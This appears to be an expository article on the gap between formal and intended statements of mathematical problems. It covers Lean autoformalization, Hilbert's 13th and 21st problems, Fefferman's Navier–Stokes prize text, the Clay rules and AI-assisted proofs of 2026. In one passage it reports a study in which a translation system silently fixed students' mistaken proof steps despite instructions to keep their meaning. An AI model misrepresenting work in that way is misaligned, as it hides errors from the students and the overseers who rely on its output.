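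Attempts to formalize a problem can also improve its informal statement. Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that no (k − 2)th power of a prime divides. The answer is obviously no if some prime's (k − 2)th power divides every value, and the original wording did not exclude that case. The informal statement gained a condition excluding it, along with other conditions, after several attempts to write the problem in Lean.

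*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent translates mathematics into Lean. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. It tried to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks, and Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 of those, and human reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades, agreed that 54 were wrong. At least 27% of the accepted translations therefore had the wrong meaning. Access to the error messages helped the agent produce more translations that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the judges' test of meaning.

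*LeanSide* (2026), a study of software that translates students' proofs into Lean, describes how that happens. A student might forget a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and try to multiply two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean can't compile such a step, so the system repaired it, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%), so it was less faithful on the steps where students needed to hear about a mistake.

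Newer models are much better at translating textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each, compared with 21% when GPT-5.2 translated them in a single attempt. It rejected 54 of the new models' compiling translations, but a review by other AI models, which Zhang and colleagues had checked against human verdicts, found the translation at fault in only four of those. The judge may also have accepted some wrong translations, since people disagreed with about 4% of acceptances in earlier audits. Textbook statements also mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines, while research problems often need new definitions.

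### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to agree on the statement before anyone has a proof. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the Formal Conjectures library, which keeps numbered versions that nobody can change later. Its statements have served as fixed targets for several major results of 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution of the Hopf problem, which concerns the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI also adapted the library's Navier–Stokes statement with only cosmetic changes.

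A statement reviewed in advance can still contain errors. The library's version of problem 124, for example, contained an unintended extra condition. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, but a proof that did would have established less than people thought.

Another method is to have several people formalize the same problem separately and then prove in Lean that each version implies the others. Zhang and colleagues tried an automated form of this on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and proved 113 pairs equivalent. The search for proofs was limited, so the other 70 pairs may also be equivalent. Agreement is weaker evidence when every version comes from an AI model, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement also can't reveal a misunderstanding that all the translators share.

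Definitions can be tested on cases where the answer is known. Someone who defines the density of a set of whole numbers can check the definition by proving that the even numbers have density 1/2. Trying to prove that the definition of polynomial growth covers the whole numbers would have revealed the problem at n = 0. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are now tests of this kind or basic facts about new definitions.

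Short statements built from familiar definitions are the safest. *OEIS Open* uses conjectures about integer sequences partly for this reason, since most of them need only whole numbers and elementary operations. By contrast, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a Clay problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's statement of the classification of the finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

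Buzzard thinks that Axiom's system proving the statement is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Mathematicians already knew that the classification was true, so if a wrong definition had left one group off the list, the statement would have been false and the proof would have failed. This argument doesn't rule out a definition that let in too many groups, because that would have made the theorem easier to prove. It is also weaker for an open conjecture, because nobody knows beforehand whether the intended statement is true.

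### A short statement with an enormous proof

The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved along with the original hypothesis, is almost the reverse of a problem like 728. Everyone agrees on the question, and the formal statement takes about twenty lines, but nobody could read the proof.

The Riemann zeta function comes from adding 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. A Dirichlet L-function comes from adding χ(n)/nˢ, where the weights χ(n) satisfy χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n) and repeat with a fixed period. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Alpöge's release contains 175,187 files, and *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* locates the whole claim in two short ones. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the line about the zeta function, which comes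 from Mathlib, but the lines about L-functions were new.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-line statement clause by clause and finds that the word "strictly" is essential. If odd numbers have weight 1 and even numbers have weight 0, for example, the resulting L-function is (1 − 2⁻ˢ) times the zeta function. The first factor is 0 at s = 2πi/log 2, about 9.06i, so the L-function has a zero with real part 0. If Alpöge had written "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", the formal statement would have been false.

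Machines checked the proof within about a day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that every file compiled and that the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. An independently written kernel accepted the exported proof in less than 28 minutes. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), having used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's.

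A human-written proof of the same hypothesis was received very differently. On the day Alpöge released the code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Understanding Alpöge's proof is taking longer. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) ranked three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by how well people had digested them. He put this one last, behind two results on fluid equations that came with written proofs. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the original files contained any comments. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools it needed, including established theories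 that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

Much of the length turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge later admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, and the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Volunteers who tried to shorten the Lean code by deleting unused parts could remove only about 8%, and the result did not compile. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and its documented edition about 300,000. The compact edition proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. An ordinary computer can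 check it in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the proof into three stages. The first uses deep results from modern number theory to show that certain sums over primes stay below roughly √x throughout arbitrarily late ranges of x. The second shows that this bound rules out zeros with real part above 1/2. The third rules out zeros with real part below 1/2, because a symmetry of the functions pairs each of them with a zero whose real part is above 1/2. The second and third stages use well-understood methods, so the difficulty lies in the first.

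People have made the least progress on that first stage. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of several AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that builds on Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide. It also starts from a bound on a sum over primes, and readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part of that bound.

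## How mathematicians handled gaps in wording before AI

Long before AI, mathematicians sometimes answered a famous problem as written but left open the question that many of their colleagues cared about. Two well-documented cases come from the list of 23 problems the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900. In both cases, the credit people received depended on how others interpreted Hilbert's problem.

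### Hilbert's 13th problem: which functions count

The 13th problem concerns the solution of polynomial equations. A root of an equation depends on all the coefficients, but a good substitution can reduce the number of quantities that matter. Take the cubic equation t³ + pt + q = 0, where p is not zero. Substituting t = √p · s and dividing by p√p gives

s³ + s + q/(p√p) = 0,

so s depends only on the single number q/(p√p). Harder substitutions reduce the general equation of degree five to functions of one variable in a similar way. For degree seven, they lead to

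t⁷ + at³ + bt² + ct + 1 = 0,

which still has three coefficients. Hilbert believed that nobody could solve this equation by combining functions of only two variables, and he asked for a proof.

In the 1900 text he let the solver use any continuous functions of two variables. (Roughly speaking, a continuous function is one whose values never jump.) In 1957 Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold proved that, with this much freedom, the task is possible after all. Functions of one variable are enough, together with addition. Multiplication is a simple example, because

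xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

needs only addition and the one-variable operations of squaring, changing sign and dividing by 4. Kolmogorov showed that on a cube, every continuous function of three variables is a sum of seven terms of the form F(g(x) + h(y) + k(z)). *Comments on J. F. Ritt's book "Integration in Finite Terms"* (2019) describes the theorem as "totally unexpected" and as a negative solution to the 13th problem.

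However, the one-variable functions in Kolmogorov's formula are generally jagged and have nothing to do with algebra. Anatoliy Vitushkin had already proved in 1954 that the answer changes if every function must have a given number of derivatives, because some functions of three variables are then not combinations of equally smooth functions of two.

Many specialists think that Hilbert had algebraic functions in mind. The value of an algebraic function is a root of a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the inputs, as √x is a root of t² − x. *Hilbert's 13th Problem for Algebraic Groups* (Reichstein, 2022) defines the resolvent degree of the general equation of degree n as the smallest d for which every root can be reached in finitely many steps, each using algebraic functions of at most d variables. Mathematicians know that 2, 3 and 4 variables are enough for degrees 6, 7 and 8 respectively,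 and Hilbert conjectured that fewer would not be enough. *Hilbert's 13th problem in prime characteristic* (Edens and Reichstein, 2024) reports that all three conjectures were still open in June 2024. Nobody had yet proved that even one polynomial equation, of any degree, needs functions of more than one variable.

There is evidence for both readings. Hilbert's reference to continuous functions supports the reading that Kolmogorov and Arnold answered. But the problem is about solving equations, and in a 1927 paper Hilbert used algebraic functions to treat the equation of degree nine. Also, when the coefficients of a degree-seven equation vary and return to their starting values, its seven roots can change places. *Tschirnhaus transformations after Hilbert* (2020) points out that the 1957 theorem answers Hilbert only if he was asking about one of these roots at a time, and about functions with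 a single value for each input.

If Hilbert meant algebraic functions, the theorem solves his problem only as written, yet mathematicians have treated it as a major discovery. It deserves that status because it revealed something about all continuous functions that specialists did not expect, and it would be worth knowing even if Hilbert had never posed the problem.

The label "solved" may still have done some harm. *Tschirnhaus transformations after Hilbert* reports that work on every form of the problem "largely collapsed" after 1957, although Arnold spent four decades trying to draw attention to the algebraic version. According to *Resolvent degree, Hilbert's 13th Problem and geometry* (2018), Richard Brauer published the first explicit definition of resolvent degree only in 1975. Arnold and Goro Shimura gave an equivalent one a year later, apparently without knowing of Brauer's paper,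 and the idea then lay dormant again. So the version many people regard as the intended problem was not defined exactly until 18 years after others had called the problem solved. But people may also have stayed away because the algebraic problem is extremely hard and nobody had a method for proving that several variables are necessary.

Even the phrase "algebraic functions" leaves choices open. The substitution for the cubic equation divides by p√p, and Askold Khovanskii showed around 1970 that without division, algebraic functions of one variable are not enough to solve the general equation of degree five, though they are enough when division is allowed. The number system matters too. Edens and Reichstein showed that all three of Hilbert's conjectures can fail in systems where adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0.

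### Hilbert's 21st problem: an error between two readings

Hilbert's 21st problem concerns differential equations in a complex variable z. The equation y′ = y/(2z), for example, has the solution y = √z. If z travels once around the singular point 0 and returns to its starting point, √z changes sign. When there are several unknown functions, a trip around a singular point replaces each function by a combination of all of them, and a matrix records the combination. Hilbert asked for a proof that, for any singular points and matrices satisfying an obvious consistency condition, there is a linear differential equation "of the Fuchsian class" that has them.

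The answer depends on what sort of equation counts.

| Reading | Does such an equation always exist? | Main credit |
|---|---|---|
| A single equation with no additional singular points | No | Henri Poincaré, who counted the constants in the 1880s |
| A system whose solutions grow no faster than some power of 1/(z − a) near each singular point a | Yes | Josip Plemelj, 1908 |
| A system whose coefficients grow no faster than 1/(z − a) itself | No | Andrei Bolibrukh, 1989 |

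The first reading fails because a single second-order equation with four singular points has only eight adjustable constants, while describing the matrices takes nine numbers. With three singular points, both counts are five, so this difficulty does not arise.

Of the other two readings, the first restricts the solutions and the second restricts the coefficients. Specialists call a system regular if it meets the first restriction and Fuchsian if it meets the second. The system y₁′ = y₂/z², y₂′ = 0 has the solutions y₂ = c and y₁ = d − c/z, where c and d are constants. These grow no faster than 1/z near 0, so the system is regular, but the coefficient 1/z² grows too fast for the system to be Fuchsian.

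Plemelj proved that a regular system always exists and claimed that a Fuchsian one does too. Mathematicians accepted this as the solution of the 21st problem for more than 70 years. In the early 1980s, some noticed that the last step of Plemelj's argument works only if at least one of the matrices can be made diagonal by a change of coordinates. Bolibrukh then found a case with three unknown functions and four singular points in which no Fuchsian system exists. He and Vladimir Kostov later proved independently that one always exists if the matrices cannot be simultaneously broken down into smaller blocks.

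Plemelj now gets credit for the theorem about regular systems and Bolibrukh for the negative answer about Fuchsian ones. Hilbert's text supports both readings of the problem. He used the word "Fuchsian", but in the next lines he described the task as finding n functions that become infinite only to a finite order at the singular points, which is the condition Plemelj satisfied.

Unlike Kolmogorov and Arnold, Plemelj made a mistake. The ambiguity probably helped to hide it, because the two conditions are equivalent for a single equation, and a reader could easily have assumed the same for systems. Anyone writing the problem in Lean would have had to choose one condition, and Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

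### The official text on fluids

The Clay Mathematics Institute asked specialists to write exact descriptions of its prize problems. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the one for the Navier–Stokes equations. Let u(x, t) be the velocity of the fluid at the point x and time t, p(x, t) the pressure, ν > 0 the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f(x, t) the outside force, or forcing term. The equations are

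∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

div u = 0

with a given starting velocity u(x, 0) = u₀(x).

The first equation is Newton's second law. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves, and the right side adds up friction, pressure and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. A flow is "smooth" if one can differentiate its velocity and pressure as often as one likes. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can blow up.

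Fefferman, in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asked for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every allowed starting velocity has a solution that is smooth for all time |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every unit cube | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any allowed smooth force | For some starting velocity and some force, no solution is smooth for all time |
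| D | A pattern that repeats in every unit cube | Any allowed smooth force | The same |

In A and C, the starting velocity and all its derivatives must fade faster than any inverse power of the distance from the origin. The force must fade in the same way over space and time, and the total kinetic energy of a solution must stay below some fixed limit. In B and D, the repeating pattern replaces the conditions on distance and energy, but the force must still fade over time.

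Fefferman explained that he offered four statements "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

### Why C is not the opposite of A

A is false only if some starting velocity leads to blowup when the force is zero. C requires only that some combination of a starting velocity and a force leads to blowup. Since zero is an allowed force, an unforced blowup would refute A and prove C. A forced blowup would prove C but leave A open, because the same fluid might stay smooth without the force, so A and C could both be true. B and D are related in the same way, provided that the pressure repeats as well as the velocity.

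An equation with a single unknown shows that this is possible. Suppose that a quantity y changes at the rate

y′ = y⁴ sin² y.

The right side of y′ = y⁴ sin² y is 0 whenever y is a multiple of π, and a solution can never cross such a value. Every solution therefore stays between two neighbouring multiples of π, or sits on one, and remains finite forever. Adding a constant force of 1 gives y′ = 1 + y⁴ sin² y. Solutions now always increase at a rate of at least 1, so multiples of π no longer stop them. A solution starting from 0 reaches π by time π, and for each k ≥ 1 it takes less than 1/(πk²) to go from kπ to (k + 1)π. These later times add up to less than π/6, so y becomes infinite before time 3.7. The force can fade away smoothly afterwards, as Fefferman's conditions require. For this equation, the counterparts of A and C are both true.

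C gives a solver considerable freedom to choose the force. Anybody can write down a smooth incompressible flow and use the first Navier–Stokes equation to calculate the force that would produce it. If the flow blows up, the force normally does too. To prove C, a solver has to arrange the flow so that the infinite terms cancel and the force stays smooth. This is a serious mathematical problem, unlike the trivial reading of problem 728. But the resulting force may be very unlike any in nature. Fefferman's text gives gravity as an example of an outside force, but uniform gravity doesn't affect whether a fluid blows up, because a change in the pressure cancels it exactly. The conditions in C also exclude uniform gravity, because it doesn't fade with distance.

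It is unclear whether Fefferman intended to let solvers use an artificial force. His mention of "leeway" suggests that he deliberately made the breakdown statements broader than the opposites of A and B. But in the discussion that follows, he writes that either A and B hold or some smooth starting velocity leads to a finite blowup time, and he gives no sign that a force might produce a different answer. He may have wanted to be generous and assumed that C would still keep "the heart of the problem".

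Other people usually discussed the problem without a force. Trefethen, writing while it was still open, asks whether "certain initial conditions" might generate singularities and never mentions an external force. After OpenAI proved C in September 2026, Howlett (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of the unforced version. By then the experts had a reason to stress the difference, so Trefethen's earlier description is better evidence of what people had expected.

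On its page *Navier-Stokes Equation*, the Clay Mathematics Institute asks whether solutions exist and whether they are unique, but none of the four statements in the prize text requires a proof of uniqueness. The difference between existence and uniqueness became important when readers found a gap in the rules for repeating fluids.

### The pressure that did not have to repeat

In the original versions of B and D, Fefferman required the velocity of a solution to repeat in every unit cube but forgot to require the same of the pressure. This allows a fluid to start moving with no outside force. Take any unforced solution with velocity u and pressure p, and any smooth path a(t) for which a(0) = 0 and a′(0) = 0. Define a new velocity and pressure by

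v(x, t) = u(x − a(t), t) + a′(t)

q(x, t) = p(x − a(t), t) − a″(t) · x.

The new flow is the old one carried along the path. To check the first Navier–Stokes equation, we compare the left sides for v and u. Moving the pattern adds −(a′ · ∇)u to the rate of change over time. The extra velocity adds (a′ · ∇)u to the second term, and the two cancel. This leaves the extra acceleration a″, which the new slope in the pressure supplies exactly. The new velocity still repeats in every cube and equals the old velocity at time 0, so the same starting data have infinitely many unforced solutions.

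The simplest case is a fluid at rest with zero pressure. Let a(t) = (t², 0, 0). The new velocity is (2t, 0, 0) and the new pressure is −2x₁, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x. The whole fluid accelerates in one direction although no external force acts on it, because the pressure falls by 2 with every unit of distance in that direction, without limit. A path with a′(t) = (t/(1 − t), 0, 0) even makes the velocity infinite at time 1.

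That infinite velocity doesn't refute B or prove D. B requires only that some smooth solution exist, and the fluid that stays at rest is one. To prove D, a solver must show that every solution fails. The limit on energy rules out this trick in A and C, because an infinite fluid moving at a constant speed has infinite energy.

In 2010 Jormakka published *Solutions to Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equations for Incompressible Fluids* in the *Electronic Journal of Differential Equations*. The article used non-periodic pressure to construct a smooth solution that could not continue for all time. In an updated version, *Solutions to 3-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations for incompressible fluid*, last revised in 2012, he argued that the result solved the Clay problem, answered criticism of it and discussed how to correct the official problem statement. But researchers and the Clay Institute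 continued to treat the problem as open. Specialists knew the pressure trick well as a symmetry of the equations, so it did not surprise them as the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem had.

The official text now ends with an erratum that requires the pressure to repeat, but the erratum itself contains a slip. Fefferman says to add the condition to equation 8, which concerns the starting velocity and the force. A second correction refers to equation 10 but plainly replaces equation 12. Both numbers seem to be two too low, so the pressure condition belongs in equation 10, where Fefferman requires the velocity to repeat.

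### What the loophole did to the force

Leaving out the condition that the pressure must repeat allows a fluid to start moving by itself. More strangely, it also makes the forced and unforced problems for repeating fluids equivalent, as Tao (2011) proved in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem*. If every unforced fluid has a smooth solution, so does every forced one.

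The proof uses the same kind of moving frame. Tao first removes the average of the force over the cube, since that part only pushes the whole fluid along. He then lets the frame accelerate, so that after time t it has moved a distance proportional to t². In this frame, the pattern of pushes sweeps past at ever greater speed. If the direction of motion never lines up with the repeating grid, each push soon gives way to an opposing one, and for a fast enough sweep the force has almost no net effect. The forced fluid then behaves almost like an unforced one, which has a smooth solution by assumption. Tao shows that a solution still exists under this small disturbance. Returning to the original frame gives a solution with the original force, but its pressure slopes forever.

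D, as Fefferman first worded it, was therefore the exact opposite of B, so anybody who proved it would have shown that an unforced fluid can blow up. The erratum hardly affected B, because one can always convert an unforced solution into one with repeating pressure. But it made D easier to prove, since a proof now has to rule out only solutions with repeating pressure. By correcting this flaw in the wording, Fefferman separated the forced problem from the unforced one.

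Tao proposed the same correction in his paper and called the result a "repaired" conjecture. He also said this was the only case he knew of where a theorem about unforced fluids implied one about forced fluids. A careful reader therefore had reason to suspect, 15 years before OpenAI's proof, that C might be true even if A was also true.

Tao also found that A becomes false if its conditions on the starting velocity are loosened to require only that the velocity be smooth and that it and its first derivatives have finite total size, measured by the integral of their squares. He constructed a starting velocity of this kind for which no smooth solution exists even for a moment. Distant parts of the fluid affect the pressure everywhere at once, and the pressure then varies too roughly in time at the first instant to count as smooth, though the fluid does not become infinitely fast. Tao called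 this a technicality and repaired the statement by asking for full smoothness only after time 0. Fefferman's stricter condition on the velocity at large distances had already excluded the example.

Tao mainly wanted to find one formulation strong enough to make these distinctions unimportant. He showed that if repeating fluids have well-behaved solutions for all time under a broad class of forces, including some that are not smooth, then A and B are true and C and D are false. Proving that such solutions always exist would therefore have solved the problem under every reading. For anyone trying to prove blowup instead, the safest target was an unforced blowup in the whole of space, which would refute A as well as prove C.

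### The prize rules

For a Millennium Prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute considers only a complete solution to a problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description", not a paper that deals only with closely related scientific questions. This rule is in the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* of September 2018, which its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* page treats as current. For example, Fefferman described blowup in fluids without viscosity as open and very important, but a proof of it would not win the prize. An earlier version of the rules allowed the institute's scientific advisers to recommend a prize for work that fully resolved the questions behind a problem, even if it did not exactly match the official wording.

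The current rules cover counterexamples that don't settle the intended problem. If a counterexample "effectively resolves" a problem, its author may receive the full prize. If the problem survives with new wording or a special case excluded, the institute may pay a smaller amount from other funds and keep the million-dollar prize available.

The history of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven problems, shows why such a provision makes sense. The conjecture is that certain features of a geometric space come from smaller spaces inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. An older form allowed those smaller spaces to be combined using only whole numbers, and Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch disproved it in 1961. The prize version, as given in MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, allows fractions and is not refuted by their counterexample. William Hodge had also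 proposed a more general conjecture. Alexander Grothendieck refuted it in 1969 in a five-page paper, *Hodge's general conjecture is false for trivial reasons*, and supplied the corrected version that specialists still study. After the original Hirsch conjecture about polyhedra was disproved, mathematicians likewise still had a weaker version to study.

The smaller award does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem. For that problem and for P versus NP, the rules apply the standard procedure to a resolution "in either direction". "Either direction" is clear for P versus NP, because the two possible answers are exact opposites. The rules also treat proofs of A and C as opposite directions, but both statements could be true. If somebody proves C with a force and leaves A open, the rules allow only a full prize or none.

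The institute still decides in its "sole discretion" whether a solution has satisfactorily answered the questions in the official description. It considers a prize only after at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution. To judge acceptance, it may look at the number and quality of papers, conferences and awards devoted to the work. It will also consider whether the solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and it may include those people in the award.

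In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged that it had written the rules when computer-checked proof was much less developed. It said that the principles behind them, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remained valid. Mathematicians can accept a proof of C in that sense and still consider A the more important problem, so acceptance does not determine which problem the prize should reward.

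## Navier–Stokes in 2026: blowup with a force, then without one

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of Fefferman's prize text, the two that let a solver choose an outside force. This solved the problem as written, but did not show that a fluid can blow up without such a force. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that it can. In the ten weeks between, mathematicians had to judge a correct and very difficult proof without knowing whether blowup required the force.

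### Adding ever finer layers

The forced approach goes back to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his work with Diego Córdoba, his adviser in Madrid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most people looking for singularities in fluid equations at the time used computer simulations, but Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba worked without computers.

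Tao explained their strategy with an abstract equation,

N(u) = f.

Here u is the flow, f is the outside force, and N(u) is the sum of all the other terms in the equation of motion. In an unforced fluid, N(u) must equal 0. A solver who may choose the force can start from any flow and set f equal to N(u).

A simple example shows why this freedom isn't enough. Take a smooth swirl φ(x) that fits inside a ball, write τ for the time left before the singularity, and let

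u = log(1/τ) · φ(x/√τ).

The swirl shrinks to a point while its speed grows without limit and its energy falls to zero. But the force required also becomes infinite, growing roughly as log(1/τ)/τ as τ approaches zero. Fefferman ruled out such examples by requiring a smooth force.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build the flow in stages. Suppose that they already have a coarse flow u_lo with a well-behaved force f_lo. Shortly before the blowup time they add a much finer layer of motion, u_hi, which changes the force to f_lo + f_hi. They want the new layer to be strong and the extra force to be tiny, so they look for a layer with

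N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo) ≈ 0.

Because a force is allowed, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa can add the error left by the "≈" to f and start on the next layer. Without a force, they would have to remove that error completely.

The coarse flow does the work of making the fine layer strong. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (2023), in *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations with uniform C^{1,1/2-ε} ∩ L² force*, used a coarse flow that looks like (x₁, −x₂, 0) near the origin. It pulls fluid away from the origin in one direction and draws it in from another. They then added a fine layer of vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. If the layer hardly affects itself, the first component ω₁ of its vorticity satisfies

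∂ω₁/∂t + (x₁, −x₂, 0) · ∇ω₁ = ω₁.

For a parcel of fluid moving with the flow, ω₁ therefore grows like eᵗ, or about 150-fold in five units of time. The layer eventually becomes strong enough to produce its own stretching flow near the origin, which amplifies a finer layer. A stretching flow ten times as strong produces the same amplification in a tenth of the time. If each layer is ten times as strong as the one before, the stages take 1, 1/10, 1/100, … units of time, and infinitely many of them finish by time 10/9.

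This works only if the layers don't disturb one another too much. Tao observed that there is "barely any feedback" from the fine layers to the coarse ones. A strong layer can also disturb itself, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa designed layers in which most of that effect cancels.

### Why the force was rough

Each layer leaves behind a small smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose the force from the nth layer has size 10^(−1.5n) and varies over a length of 10⁻ⁿ. Taking a derivative then multiplies its size by 10ⁿ. The first derivatives have size 10^(−0.5n) and add up to something finite, but the second derivatives have size 10^(0.5n) and do not.

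That is about as smooth as the force in the 2023 paper, which has one derivative and nearly half of another. The blowup was still striking because the velocity lost even its first derivative, making the fluid's motion much rougher than the force driving it. In *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (2024), Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng obtained blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, again with a force of limited smoothness.

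To make the total force smooth, the contributions have to shrink faster than any power of 10ⁿ grows. Contributions of size 10^(−n²) would do, because their kth derivatives have size 10^(kn − n²), which tends rapidly to 0 for every k. Viscosity makes this harder because it damps a ripple a hundred times faster when the wavelength is ten times shorter, so it first destroys the finest layers, which the method depends on.

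### The results of September

Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge spent about a year extending this method with the help of language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 15 August 2026 they had a proof of blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and a week later the proof passed a check in Lean. They published it shortly before midnight on 7 September, together with results for two simpler models. These were the porous medium equation, for fluid seeping through a material such as sand, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already handled, and the two-dimensional Boussinesq equation, for fluid that moves because some parts are lighter than others. Buckmaster had wanted more time to make the papers readable, and he apologised for one of them, which he called "AI slop".

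OpenAI followed about twelve hours later. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They gave statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. They also gave agents easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that an unforced Euler fluid can blow up. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof.

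A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) gives the length of the Navier–Stokes manuscript as 166 pages and the Euler manuscript as 57.

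| Date | Equation | Outside force | Proof by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Porous medium, Boussinesq, Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster |
| 8 September | Euler | None | OpenAI |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI turned to the forced problem after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress, and said that almost nobody else had been using that approach. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It recognised their priority on forced Euler. It also said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to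 have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

OpenAI tried every version of the problem, while most people had concentrated on the unforced statements. A company with thousands of agents can work on all four versions at once and publish whichever it solves first, so the wording of each version can affect which result appears.

### How the forced vortex works

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest and develops a single shrinking vortex. In the middle of the vortex, fluid spirals towards a vertical axis and escapes upwards and downwards. It spins faster as it approaches the axis, although viscosity carries some of the spin away.

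Let τ again be the time left. The radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100, so the core becomes more and more slender. Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). Energy is proportional to the square of the speed times the volume, which gives

τ^(−1 − 2h) × τ^(3/2 − h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

The energy of the core tends to 0, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy. If h is 0.005, then by the time τ has fallen from 1 to one millionth, the speed has grown about a thousandfold and the energy of the core has fallen to roughly a thousandth.

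Far from the axis, the fluid only circles, more slowly at greater distances, and needs no force. The difficulty is in the ring-shaped region between the core and this outer flow, where the two flows don't fit together and an external force that made up the difference would become infinite.

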